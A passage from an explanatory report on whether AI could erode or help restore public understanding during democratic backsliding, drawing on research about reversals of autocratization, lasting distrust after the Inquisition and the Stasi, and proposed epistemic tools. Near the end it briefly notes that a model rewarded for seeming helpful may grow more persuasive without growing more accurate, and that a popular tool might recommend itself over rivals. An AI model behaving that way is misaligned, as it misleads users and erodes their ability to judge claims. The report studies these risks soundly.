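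Both the improvement and the decline of public understanding have limits. Even excellent tools can't remove all uncertainty about the future. Propaganda can't make people believe just anything, since they can check some claims against their own experience and hear what people in other countries say. But Forethought warns that AI might make outside sources harder to reach, and suggests in a footnote that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement.

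### How often countries reverse a democratic decline

The historical record can show how well countries have recovered without AI, but not how AI will affect these brakes. The best long-run data cover democratic institutions, which are only a rough guide to public understanding.

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (*When Autocratization is Reversed*, 2024) searched for reversals of democratic decline in every country since 1900. Following V-Dem's usual threshold, they count a fall of at least 0.1 on its electoral democracy index as a decline. A reversal is a rise of at least 0.1 that begins within five years of the end of the decline.

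| Period | Finished declines | Reversed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 to about 1994 | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| About 1994 to 2022 | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% |

In 93 percent of the reversals, the country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy or exceeded it. In the version published in 2025, which adds another year of data, 52 percent of all declines and 73 percent of recent ones were reversed.

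The recent share is probably too high because it leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. A sharp recovery ends a decline, so the figures include countries that recovered quickly but omit those whose rulers are still tightening control. If none of the 40 were reversed, the share would be 37 percent.

Whether a recovery counts as a reversal also depends little on how long it lasts. Argentina's democracy score rose from 0.1 in 1972 to 0.57 in 1974, which counts as a full recovery from the coup of 1966, but the army seized power again in 1976. The country's return to democracy in 1983 has lasted more than forty years, yet it doesn't count as a reversal because it began six years after the decline ended, and the limit is five.

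Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined whether countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back kept their regained level of democracy for five years. About 82 percent did before 1994, but only about 10 percent have since. The two recent successes, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies in the sixth year. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that in 36 of the 68 reversals that restored a country's earlier level of democracy, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end.

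Their test is strict because a country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half of what Nord and colleagues require for a decline. A country can therefore fail and still be a democracy. The article's counts and percentages also don't quite match. It lists 21 recoveries since 1994, but five of them ended in 2022, too recently to judge whether they will last. If all five did, the success rate would be a third, still far below the earlier rate.

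Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail, and public confusion is only a small part of them. First, the old ruler's appointees remain in office, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the new government's efforts to depoliticise the media. Second, new leaders come to like the powers they inherit. Third, conditions abroad and public attitudes have become less favourable to democracy, partly because of polarisation and foreign disinformation. In Brazil, for example, many citizens still believe Jair Bolsonaro's false claim that the 2022 election was rigged. The first two reasons fit the view that the outcome depends on force and organisation.

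Long declines in democracy are especially hard to reverse. According to V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025), countries that recovered had typically halted the decline within about four years of its start. No democracy that broke down had regained its earlier level after declining for more than a decade, except possibly Bolivia. Hungary's voters have since removed a government that had ruled for sixteen years, but it is too early to say how fully the country's democracy will recover. Long declines may be harder to reverse because long rule damages the means of recovery, or because the rulers who last were the hardest to remove from the start.

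The same V-Dem brief named Zambia and the Maldives as recent examples of recovery. A year later, Nord and colleagues reported in the *Democracy Report 2026* that Zambia had become an autocracy again and that democracy in the Maldives had begun to decline. Only ten such recoveries were under way in 2025.

Some of the conditions for public understanding seem to recover fairly early. Government censorship had eased in 11 of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, while the independence of high courts had improved in only eight. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, which used data on 202 countries, found that polarisation rose before democracies collapsed and fell after countries democratised. But a free press doesn't guarantee a well-informed public, and countries that recover within a few years may be those where public understanding was never badly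 damaged.

### Distrust that outlasts the regime

Some effects of censorship and surveillance have lasted much longer than the governments responsible. The Spanish Inquisition, which tried people for heresy between 1478 and 1834, is an extreme case. More than a quarter of its trials were about things people had said or written. Cases began with secret denunciations and relied on testimony from relatives and acquaintances.

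Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, collected records of 67,521 Inquisition trials. For each Spanish municipality, they took the years with surviving records and calculated the share in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They compared this share with modern data on education and trust, allowing for differences in population, geography and social class.

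Where the Inquisition was active in half of all years, the share of people with secondary or higher education (47.5 percent on average) is 2.7 percentage points lower than where it was never active. But this comparison is extreme. A more typical gap between two municipalities is one standard deviation in persecution, which corresponds to a share only about 0.3 points lower. It also corresponds to trust that is 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations lower, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 48th or 49th.

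Drelichman and colleagues found that the Inquisition was five times as active in Castilian municipalities with a hospital, a sign of wealth in the early 1500s, as in those without one. This suggests that it didn't target places that were already poor and distrustful, though they say they can't strictly establish causation. Critics of such studies object that centuries of other events separate the supposed cause from its effect. Drelichman and colleagues reply that the Inquisition's activity also predicts where the ultra-conservative Carlist movement was strong in the decades after the Inquisition was abolished.

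The evidence from East Germany is better. In the 1980s about 1 percent of the population secretly informed on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the secret police. Stasi district offices differed in how heavily they used informers, but the central government in Berlin decided most other policies. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) therefore compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To rule out purely local reasons for recruiting informers, it uses only the part of each county's informer density that could be predicted from the rest of its district.

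An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers reduced trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 46th. It also reduced monthly income by 84 euros and made people less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. *‘Forgetting’ or ‘Precipitation’*, an article on the Qing dynasty's persecution of writers in China, cites earlier findings that also link that persecution to lower trust today, as well as to less basic education in the early twentieth century.

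People who distrust strangers are probably less willing to risk acting with them, so surveillance could make a population easier to rule long after the surveillance ends. But the measured effects are small, and they didn't prevent Spain or eastern Germany from becoming democratic. The studies measure trust and education, not whether people understand what their government is doing. They also concern organised repression, so they can't show that an unplanned decline in understanding would have similar lasting effects.

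### Tools that might help people recover

If AI can damage public understanding, it might also help repair it. Forethought and Hadshar describe several tools that could do this. The possible abuses in the last column are illustrations.

| Tool | What it would do | Who would need to use it | How a ruler could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source tracing | Show where a claim came from and what supports it | Much of the public, for the full benefit | Certify only official sources |
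| Public track records | Show how often a person or outlet has been right | Much of the public, for the full benefit | Decide which mistakes count |
| Crowd-written notes | Attach corrections to misleading posts | Many users from rival political camps | Get supporters or fake accounts to write and rate notes |
| Automated open-source investigation | Search public records and images for evidence | A few journalists | Identify protesters and journalists' sources |
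| Forecasting aids | Estimate the likely results of a decision | A few influential people | Predict which opponents will give in |

Each tool addresses a particular weakness. Source tracing would reveal that six newspapers' warnings all came from one agency report. A public track record would make it harder for a government to persuade voters that an excellent newspaper is unreliable. An investigation tool could have shown Hungarian readers who owned their local paper.

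Forethought and Hadshar report no measured effects for any of these tools, so they argue mainly from how the tools are meant to work. In the most closely related experiments, chatbots helped voters learn about ballot proposals and weakened conspiracy beliefs, but fact-checks also made people doubt true statements. None of these experiments tested whether better information helped anyone stop a power grab.

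A tool that works in a trial may do little in practice, and crowd-written notes are an example. On the social network X, a note appears only after users who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This rule makes notes harder for one side to control, but it also delays them. Suppose a note halves further sharing of a false post, but appears after 80 percent of the sharing that would have happened without it. The note then prevents only 10 percent of the total. In a country where the two sides agree on almost nothing, many accurate notes might never appear.

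Researchers could better test the whole theory by giving an investigation tool to randomly chosen newsrooms and measuring how soon each newsroom reported a change such as the new rules for choosing electoral commissioners. They could then see whether earlier reports led to earlier court cases or protests. If the reports came sooner but nobody acted sooner, lack of understanding was probably not what had held people back.

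### Whether anyone can just build them

Hadshar argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that such tools are unusually practical because "you can just go and build stuff" without first passing a law. She accepts that it is hard to get people to use them, but thinks a few important users, such as journalists or key decision-makers, can sometimes be enough. She adds that the tools would still be available if governments and AI companies both refused to adopt safer policies.

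Even if people can build a tool without a law's help, a law could still stop them from using it. People may also ignore a free and useful tool, as many of the Beijing students ignored their VPN access. Relying on a few users is risky, because a ruler then needs to intimidate or mislead only those few. The same forecasting tool could help the ruler more than the opposition, a danger Hadshar acknowledges.

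Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that as AI does more of the work of developing new tools, whoever can pay for the most computing power may build the best ones. The most likely builders or funders include AI companies and governments, so the tools may be less independent of both than Hadshar hopes. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. They may lose that advantage if computing power matters more, since irresponsible organisations can buy it too.

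Trust could then become the main obstacle. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use, so a flawed tool that became popular early could keep its lead, especially if it recommended itself over its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also build a tool that only appears neutral. Forethought calls this danger "trust lock-in" and considers it the central concern for tools that judge what is misinformation.

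The other major problem is that AI improves most easily where someone can check its answers. A program either runs or fails, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Developers can also test a forecasting model on past events if they train it only on information that predates them. But nobody can quickly check whether an argument clarifies a difficult question or merely sounds convincing. If developers reward a model for answers that people find helpful, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

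Many of the judgements that matter for stopping a power grab are of this kind. An AI system could reliably establish when the government in the invented country lowered the judges' retirement age, and estimate when the constitutional court will rule on the licensing law. It is much harder to tell whether the three laws amount to a plan to entrench the government, and the answer may become clear only after the government has entrenched itself. By then, millions of people might be using a tool that had confidently called the laws harmless.

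Forethought recommends open tools whose workings outsiders can inspect. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. Evaluation would work best for forecasts and factual claims. For harder judgements, evaluators would face the same difficulty as the developers, and any AI they used to help would also need to be checked.
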